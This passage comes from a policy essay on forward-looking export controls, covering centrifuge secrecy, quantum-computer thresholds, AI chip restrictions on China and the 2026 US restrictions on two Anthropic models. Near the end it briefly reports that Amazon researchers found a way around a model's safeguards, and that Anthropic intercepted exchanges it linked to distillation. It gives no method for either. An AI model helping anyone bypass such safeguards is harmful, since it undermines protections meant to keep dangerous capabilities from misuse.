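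Read as a timetable, Union Carbide's estimates implied that Israel or Brazil could have had weapons material by about 1967 and Egypt by 1968, but the barrier lasted longer. Secrecy may explain the delay, but Union Carbide may also have underestimated how hard the engineering was, or few governments may have tried. Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were also too high. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might have them within a decade, but only nine countries had them in 2021, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). Centrifuge secrecy cannot explain most of this difference, because several countries that could have built weapons chose not to. Kemp gives alliances, trade and international disapproval as likely reasons.

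Even a few years' delay could have been valuable. Governments had time to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, before centrifuges became easy to build. But none of the officials in 1960 presented secrecy as a way to gain time for a particular treaty, and the treaty might have come anyway.

The agreement also protected the wrong part of the technology. It kept improvements secret, but these mattered most to a company trying to make cheap fuel, and a state that wanted a few bombs could use a simpler machine. In 1960 British experts warned that someone might use published information to produce weapons material, though inefficiently. In 1967 a Commission task force still could not rule out significant progress from unclassified sources, although no more than about 600 Americans had clearance for centrifuge secrets. Burr reports that Kemp doubts Khan's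 designs gave Iran much of a head start, because Iran might have done better with the simpler Soviet type.

The centrifuge became the main commercial method of enrichment despite the secrecy. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, had told the Americans that state secrecy would discourage research and investment, but this fear proved exaggerated. The agreement let companies in the participating countries keep working, so it did much less harm than a ban would have.

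### The search for emerging technologies after 2018

In November 2018, three months after the Export Control Reform Act became law, the Commerce Department published a list of 14 categories of emerging technology and asked the public how to identify the technologies within them that mattered for national security. The categories included artificial intelligence, biotechnology, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), hypersonics and quantum information. A licence requirement for an entire category would have covered a great deal of ordinary research.

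Officials never imposed a broad control. In January 2020 they restricted a type of software that automates the analysis of aerial and satellite images. Many of the controls that followed were equally narrow, and several put into effect decisions that the Wassenaar Arrangement's members had already made. The Act's criteria gave officials questions to consider but no way to turn a broad worry about, for example, robotics into a specification that an exporter could check.

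Quantum computers first got their own entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), nearly six years after the original list. The same rule covered advanced chipmaking and metal 3D printers. The bureau justified the printer controls on the grounds that the next generation would make possible military capabilities "not yet realistically achievable" with standard machines. It justified controls on the newest transistor designs partly because it expected densely packed chips to tolerate radiation better.

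### The sliding scale for quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, and a set of qubits can be in a combination of all its possible patterns. This allows a quantum computer to solve some problems much faster. Cryptographers worry most about factoring very large numbers, because much of today's encryption relies on that being difficult.

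The control counts physical qubits, the basic units of the hardware, rather than logical qubits, which engineers make by combining many physical ones to correct errors. A physical qubit qualifies only if it works to its specification and the operator can prepare, manipulate and read it. The machine must also be able to perform an operation between any two of its working qubits, either directly or through others.

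The second quantity is the error rate of an operation called a controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is in state 1. The rule uses the average for neighbouring qubits. If each operation fails with probability e and failures are independent, the chance of completing m operations without a failure is

(1 − e)<sup>m</sup>.

This falls to one half after about 0.69/e operations. The last column of the table gives that number of operations for the highest error rate at which each size of machine needs a licence.

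| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is at or below | Operations before a failure becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% | 6,900 |
| 100–199 | 0.1% | 690 |
| 200–349 | 0.2% | 350 |
| 350–499 | 0.3% | 230 |
| 500–699 | 0.4% | 170 |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% | 140 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% | 120 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate | – |

A machine with 1,100 qubits needs 550 two-qubit operations to involve every qubit once. At an error rate of 0.6 per cent, it has about a 4 per cent chance of completing them without an error. On its own, such a machine could not run a long calculation like factoring a large number. It is valuable as a step towards machines that correct their own errors.

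The Bureau explained that it used the number of qubits as a measure of engineering progress and the error rate as a measure of quality, and that the two together were more informative than either alone. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor qubits. Larger machines can tolerate more errors and still support error correction, so the rule's error-rate threshold rises with the number of qubits. The Bureau put the highest tolerable error rate at about 1 per cent, for machines of around 2,000 qubits.

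It did not explain why the scale starts at 34 qubits, beyond writing that "a near-term generation" of machines would reach that size at the specified error rate and that this represented a high level of sophistication. A complete description of 34 qubits takes 2<sup>34</sup> numbers, or about 17 billion, which fill roughly 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A large server has that much memory and can simulate a perfect 34-qubit machine, so the smallest machines on the scale give a buyer little computing power that it could not already get. They are a very clear example of anticipatory control, because their military value lies in learning to build the next ones.

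Spain adopted matching controls in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada followed in 2024, before the United States acted. The Netherlands introduced the same thresholds too. Scientists in the field complained that governments had published no reason for the numbers. In its rule, the United States answered part of the complaint by explaining why error rates and size belong together. But it gave no calculation that outsiders could use to check the starting point or the steps, and it named no military task that a machine on the scale would make possible. Officials may have had classified reasons, but if so, nobody outside government can tell when those reasons no longer apply.

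### Parts, materials and people

The rule also covers the equipment needed to build larger machines. Many quantum processors work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, so the Bureau restricted powerful refrigerators, signal amplifiers and chips that operate in extreme cold. It admitted that the line between refrigerators for basic research and those for larger machines was "not clear-cut". Some of the chips were still in development. Other entries cover test equipment and specially purified silicon and germanium. Sellers already ship these materials with certificates of purity, so inspectors can check them easily. The restrictions on equipment resemble the Bucy task force's advice to control keystone equipment.

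The Bureau departed from Bucy's emphasis on know-how in its rules for foreign researchers. It issued a general licence that lets Chinese and Russian researchers work with controlled quantum technology in the United States, instead of requiring a deemed export licence for each one. The researchers must not be on a restricted list, and their employers must report on them every year. An employer must also report within 30 days when one of them leaves.

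The Bureau reasoned that the United States needed these researchers to keep its lead. More than half of US degrees in quantum information go to temporary residents, and companies could not find enough experts. It expected individual licensing to be "devastating" to progress. The drawback of the decision is that people can carry knowledge home. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* cites estimates that German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by five to ten years, and Khan learned about centrifuges inside the European programme. But a control that drives away the people who make the improvements could shorten the lead it is meant to protect. The Bureau kept the power to require a licence in individual cases and asked for comments on a stricter rule.

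### How close the machines have come

The quantum scale started above some of the best-known machines, unlike many of the 1990s computer thresholds. The three machines below had all appeared by the end of 2025, and the error rates are the averages their developers reported for two-qubit operations.

| Machine | Qubits | Reported error | Highest error at which that size needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
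| Willow (Google, United States, 2024) | 105 | About 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (University of Science and Technology of China, 2025) | 105 | About 0.38% | 0.1% |
| Helios (Quantinuum, United States and Britain, 2025) | 98 | About 0.08% | 0.01% |

None of the three met the test. Helios was the most accurate but had 98 qubits, so the strictest error limit applied to it. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would have needed a licence, though those two qubits would add no obvious danger. The steps make the scale easy to apply, but they also give a company a reason to stop just below a step.

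The thresholds may soon cover far more machines. In October 2025 the American company IonQ reported an error rate of 0.01 per cent on a prototype and planned to demonstrate a 256-qubit machine in 2026. A machine of that size needs an export licence if its error rate is 0.2 per cent or lower. The Chinese and American machines of 105 qubits had similar error rates, so foreign availability could become an issue around the time the control begins to affect many sales.

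### Is agreement easier before there is much trade?

Allied governments quickly adopted the quantum controls. They acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so they did not need Russia's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) described "broad technical agreement" among the partners. According to the American Institute of Physics, Alan Estevez, then the Bureau's head, argued that common controls would make it significantly harder for adversaries to develop and use the technologies.

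The American rule rewards countries that adopt similar controls. Exporters need a licence to send a controlled quantum computer to any country, unless that country is on a list of those with equivalent controls on the same item. According to *Qualms About Quantum*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the first countries listed were Australia, Japan and close allies in Western Europe. Applications for China and Russia face a presumption of denial, and the Bureau considers most other countries case by case. A government that adopts the controls gives up some sales to rivals but makes trade with the United States easier.

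Little trade was at stake when the rule appeared. The Bureau expected all its new controls, including those on chipmaking and 3D printing, to add a total of about 800 submissions to its workload. Centrifuges were not yet a commercial business in 1960 either, and the four governments reached their understanding within about a year. CoCom had more trouble in the 1970s, when more trade was at stake, which fits the idea that it is better to agree early.

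But both groups were also small and made up of close allies, which could explain their success just as well. The United States and Japan agreed on supercomputer controls in 1984, even though they already had an industry to protect, because they were the two main suppliers. Companies also objected in 1960, even without a large market. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without secrecy, and American officials expected German firms to seek compensation for their investments. The German government, however, worried more about appearing to build a bomb than about lost sales.

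An early agreement also applies only to the countries that join it. The 1960 understanding left out the Soviet Union, which already had centrifuges, and the quantum controls leave out China, which builds its own machines. The partners can still deny China components and foreign expertise, but doing so becomes more expensive as their companies begin to sell quantum computers in quantity. A government that joined when it had almost nothing to export may then want to raise the threshold for control, and it can change its national list without the others' consent.

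## Restricting AI chips for the sake of models not yet trained

The quantum and centrifuge controls came before there was much trade to lose. AI chips were already a large business and were known to work when the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, but officials had to forecast the models that buyers would later train on them.

### How a chip sale affects later models

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of them to train a model, then use the same or similar chips to run it for customers. A chip works for years, so a company that buys one today will probably use it for models that nobody has designed yet.

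The chip also becomes more useful during that time as training methods improve. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei recalls that his team estimated in 2020 that better methods cut the required computation by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thinks the rate has probably risen since. Even at the old rate, a three-year-old cluster can do work that would have needed 4.7 times as many chips when it was new.

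Chips are also easier to control than models, because only a few companies make advanced chips and nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. But if controls come late, buyers keep the chips they already have.

### The reasons for the 2022 rule

Three weeks before the rule appeared, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned the "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead in favor of seeking the largest possible lead. He considered advanced logic and memory chips foundational because progress in many other fields depends on them. He pointed to that year's restrictions on Russia, which he credited with forcing its army to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as keep new technology from them.

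One practical advantage of the sliding scale was that officials knew to release a product once the United States was a couple of generations past it. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no such cutoff, and it gives officials no way to weigh a slightly larger lead against many lost sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. Among its reasons, the Bureau cited China's current use of advanced computing to plan military operations, jam radar, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI".

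The government tightened the rule a year later and made its forward-looking rationale clearer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to improve weapons and surveillance systems. It described the 2022 controls as a response to the speed of technological progress, "consistent with" Sullivan's policy. It also said that the controls addressed current threats, so the case for them did not rest entirely on the forecast.

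The Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to control the chipmaking equipment under the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies. That section requires a period for public comment, and the Bureau thought the matter too urgent to wait for one. It imposed a unilateral American control and promised to replace it with an international one if other governments agreed.

The Bureau believed existing end-use controls were not enough because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces. A seller could not reliably tell which chips would end up in a weapons laboratory. The Bureau therefore restricted sales to the whole country.

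One public comment on foreign availability argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, and that China could eventually make better ones, though slowly and at great cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers used to design them, do need advanced chips. The commenter's prediction also weakens the case for the control less than it appears to, since the control's defenders want to make China's programme slower and more expensive. Another commenter said that the rule had significantly helped Chinese suppliers of materials. The Bureau accepted that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market. It had tried to choose "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make, and it asked the public for evidence about what China could now produce.

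Companies had also asked for more time to prepare. The Bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Any control based on future use gives buyers who hear of it early a reason to stock up.

### Why a fixed limit becomes more restrictive

The 2022 rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handled, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 5,000 (312 × 16). The H100 of 2022 scores about 15,800 and the B200 of 2024 about 36,000.

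A buyer who can get only chips rated just under 4,800 needs at least 3.3 of them to match one H100, and 7.5 to match one B200. The real disadvantage is larger, because more chips use more electricity and spend more time exchanging data. If the best chip's rating is F today and doubles every g months, and the limit stays at P, then after t months the buyer needs

(F/P) × 2<sup>t/g</sup>

chips to match one of the best. From the A100 to the B200, the rating doubled roughly every year and a half. The government could leave the rule alone and the restriction would still grow tighter.

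The computer thresholds of the 1990s seemed to do the opposite, since they became useless when officials left them unchanged. The same limit can do both. A fixed limit on chips hurts Chinese buyers more as Nvidia's chips improve, as long as those buyers have no other supplier. It loses its purpose once Chinese chipmakers sell chips above the limit in quantity, so how long it lasts depends on their progress.

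The first version of the limit was easy to get around because it applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections. For about a year, until the US government banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, Chinese developers could legally buy a chip whose arithmetic rating was more than three times the limit.

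### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it said it had trained for only about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

Critics saw evidence that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with limited computing power were learning to use it more efficiently. Meanwhile, American companies lost sales.

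Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. Models get predictably better as developers spend more computation on training them, and a more capable model is worth so much that companies do not pocket the savings from a more efficient method. They spend the same money, or more, on a better model. The argument is easier to see if a developer's effective computation is written as

E = m × C,

where C is the computation its chips can do and m is the efficiency of its methods. If a Chinese company doubles m and American companies copy the improvement, both sides' E doubles. The ratio between them is still the ratio of their chips.

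He also thought DeepSeek's costs fit the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year as methods and hardware improved. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than the American models of a year earlier, so he would have expected it to cost an eighth as much to train. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had. In his view, the controls had not yet left DeepSeek with far fewer chips than its rivals.

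Amodei expected the real test of the controls to come later, when AI became smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected such AI to need millions of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but probably not $100 billion. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and he thought this lead might last because AI systems can help build better ones. If China did get the chips, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead.

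This argument is a strong reply to the claim that efficiency makes chips unimportant. It is weaker against a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because when m rises, a country with few chips reaches that level sooner, even if its rivals stay the same distance ahead. The argument also assumes that American developers learn Chinese methods about as fast as Chinese developers learn American ones. DeepSeek had published much of its work, but companies don't have to publish theirs.

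Amodei and the critics also disagree about whether DeepSeek would have been as inventive without the controls. He denied that the controls were the main reason for its inventiveness, and every AI company has reasons to save computation, but scarcity could still have made DeepSeek try harder. A single company's success cannot settle this, and Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Others can check his prediction that the difference in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters.

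### The H20, the H200 and Huawei

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. Amodei wanted the government to ban it too, because it was good at running models, though inefficient for training them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent, though neither payment limits what buyers can do with the chips.

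Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. David Sacks, then the President's adviser on AI, argued that refusing to sell the H20 would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, and with it the income to challenge American companies abroad. Defenders of the controls worried about the models China would train on American chips. Huang and Sacks's case for selling also relied on a forecast, but about the chips Huawei would make without American competition.

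The ratings below use the rule's measure. They come from the chips' published specifications, except for Huawei's, which are outside estimates. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model.

| Chip or limit | Processing rating | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3,200 |
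| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

On paper, Huawei's chip was about five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, so a Chinese company that wanted to train a model already had a better domestic option. But Huawei's chips were in shorter supply. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, China legally imported about a million chips in 2024 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

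If the 200,000 Huawei chips had all been 910Cs, they would have had about the same total processing rating as a million H20s but only a sixth of the memory bandwidth, so they might have been an adequate substitute for training but a poor one for serving customers. Real performance would also depend on how well the chips worked together and on software, where Nvidia was stronger.

The H200 is better than Huawei's chip on both measures, so an official could not defend selling it, as one could with the H20, by pointing out that Huawei already sold something more powerful. The remaining argument for H200 sales is that they would hold back Huawei's growth.

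That argument depends on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's chip sales. AI Frontiers attributes China's low output to restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If that is right, Huawei can sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia also sells in China, and American exports add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's production. Competition from Nvidia could later make investors less willing to fund new Chinese factories. But the Chinese state supports the industry for strategic reasons, and it may keep funding it even if Nvidia takes most of the market.

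#### The terms of sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set the conditions for selling the H200 and its equivalents to China. The chip must fall below both ceilings in the table and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders for American customers or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Buyers must screen their own customers, and applicants must list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

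Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. American companies eventually stop buying an old chip, and the permitted total for China then stops growing. Newer products do not qualify for this treatment even if they are below the ceilings, so the best chip that China can buy falls further behind each year unless officials amend the rule.

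The Bureau said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is much closer to the old sliding scale than to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. It is also modest, since China could come very close to American capabilities without exceeding them.

The regulations on supercomputers and chipmaking already contained a limited foreign availability test. Officials review an application case by case, without a presumption of denial, if a foreign-made item that those regulations do not cover performs the same function. The test has no quantity requirement, so in that respect it is easier to meet than the formal procedure in Part 768. But meeting it only improves the exporter's chances of getting a license and does not end the control.

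### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own by remotely renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that companies with headquarters in China have needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, even at their foreign branches. But a data centre with other owners could buy the chips and rent them out. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

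The government closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence. The rule gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to get one. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies.

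Officials avoid the unsettled question of whether remote use of a computer is an export by regulating the shipment or transfer of the chip, which is clearly within their powers. They make the licence depend on who will use the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

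The Bureau of Industry and Security stated the link to future models more directly than it had in 2022. It wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies in these countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's official term for AI. The Bureau worried that such models could support weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it did not consider a comparable threat. But the same chips can run both kinds of program, so a data centre has to know what its customers are doing as well as who they are.

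The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 750 of them running for 90 days perform

750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations. At that rate, they would need about four years to match the computation that Meta used for its Llama 3.1 405B model. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model from scratch. It may be low to stop developers from combining several small rentals, and it also catches companies that mainly want to adapt or run a model, which the Bureau said was part of its purpose.

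Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the government issued the rule without prior notice or public comment. The market reacted quickly. The News International reported that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, had recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to The Business Times, the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent from its level at the end of October, and Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. A loss of Chinese demand would be expected to lower prices, but a few weeks of data cannot rule out other causes.

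### What the controls have changed

#### Chipmaking

The best evidence that export controls have had an effect comes from chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns on chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked a sale to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019. According to AI Frontiers, if the sale had gone ahead, SMIC would probably have bought many more machines with government support, and might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Instead, China was still a marginal producer in 2025.

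The size of this effect is uncertain, because Samsung and Intel could buy the machines and still trailed TSMC. But its direction is fairly clear, since China had an order waiting and there was no other supplier. The control met the condition that chip controls only partly meet.

#### Smuggling and concealed orders

Smuggling makes every estimate of Chinese computing power less reliable. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before 2025, ten times the output Lutnick expected from Huawei for 2025. The case also weakens Amodei's argument that a million chips would be hard to smuggle, because the shell company hid the real customer from TSMC and nobody had to hide the chips from customs officers.

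Officials have since made such deception harder. The November rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar designer's order does not need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Policymakers are also scrutinising Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

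#### Computing power

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China about 15 per cent. *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) takes these figures from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled data on individual supercomputers. Such a count misses systems that their owners keep secret. It also assigns each computer to the country where it is located, so a data centre in Malaysia whose customers are Chinese does not count as Chinese.

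A disadvantage in computing power can be converted, very roughly, into a delay. If the leader has r times as much computing power, and effective computation grows by a factor of G each year for both sides, the follower is behind by

12 × log(r) ÷ log(G)

months. With r at 5, from the national shares, and G at 4, from Amodei's estimate of falling costs at constant spending, the delay is 14 months. If spending also doubles each year, G is 8 and the delay is about nine months. National totals may be the wrong comparison, however, because a country's largest developer can have a bigger or smaller share of the chips than its rivals abroad. With r at 2.5, the middle of Amodei's guess about DeepSeek, the delay is between five and eight months.

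#### The lag of Chinese models

The published estimates of the lag are near the lower end of that range.

| Source | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with older US models | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2026 | Time for Chinese models to reach earlier US scores on a combined index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Matching of open-weight and older closed models on cyberattack tasks | 4–7 months |
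| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Internal estimate | 3–6 months |

These methods measure different things, so the table does not prove that the lag has shrunk. But it shows no sign that the lag grew as American clusters became larger, although Amodei's argument might have led one to expect that growth. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers also concluded that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models.

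The controls may have had more effect on how many people could use those models. After R1 came out, DeepSeek restricted outside developers' access to it, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. However, media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run data centres. DeepSeek could have been short of chips while other organisations held idle ones, but a country with so many idle chips can more easily make up for export controls.

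#### What developers say

Chinese developers say that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. His statement is useful evidence because a company seeking investors has little reason to advertise a weakness, but it could also be an excuse or an appeal for government help.

Most recently, people familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. These sources were anonymous, and Moonshot may not lose all of that computing power, because the rule allows licences case by case. The six-month baseline is also approximate, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight months after Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after that.

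Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay, which began before the rule took effect, though a source said the rule could push the release into 2027. One of the sources blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Critics of the controls predict this kind of substitution.

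### Separating the controls from other causes

Distillation is the most important rival explanation for recent changes in the lag. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. According to The News International, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their lag would rise to nine months without any distillation. By that estimate, access to American models' answers had shortened the lag by three to six months. A small lag in 2025 may therefore be weaker evidence about chips than it seems, and a larger lag in 2027 could result as much from American companies' safeguards as from the chip rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures as arriving at once.

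Comparing companies could help show whether computing power or distillation is the main constraint. If it is computing power, developers that rented many chips abroad should slow down more than those with large domestic clusters, even if both relied equally on distillation. If it is distillation, the companies that relied on it most should slow down most, wherever their chips are. Researchers would need to know where each company's chips were and how much it used distillation, and companies have reasons to conceal both.

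The kind of model that is delayed may also help show whether a chip shortage or the loss of distillation is responsible. A chip shortage should mainly delay very large training runs and make models more expensive to use. Losing distillation should do more harm to the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason or use tools. Z.AI's delayed model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, is exposed to both problems.

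Chinese companies can also be compared with European ones, which can buy American chips with few restrictions. If European companies trail the leading American developers by as much as Chinese companies do, the Chinese lag may be due more to money, talent or experience than to export controls. The comparison is imperfect, because China has more AI engineers and a larger domestic market than any European country. It would be more convincing if the two groups' lags had moved together before November 2026 and then diverged.

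The 90-day period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027. Models released soon after that date will probably have been trained mostly before it, so the first releases of 2027 will reveal little about the rule's effect. Chip rental prices in China should change sooner. If the rule is cutting off supply, the hourly price of renting an advanced chip should rise there while it falls elsewhere in Asia. A safeguard against distillation would not have that effect.

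## The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the last of the restrictions 18 days later. These controls applied to finished models, whereas chip controls restrict the equipment a developer needs to make them.

The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 is the version for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and send those that look risky to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence. A limited group had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April, when Anthropic warned that its skill at finding security flaws made it too risky to distribute widely. *Anthropic's Mythos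 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by early June.

### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show certain models to the government before release. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to Anthropic, that the government knew about the release and did not object.

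On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

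The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The letter did not restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Its other models stayed available.

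Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach users it wanted to exclude. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available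 again first, but only to organisations that the government had approved by name.

On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### What Anthropic agreed to do

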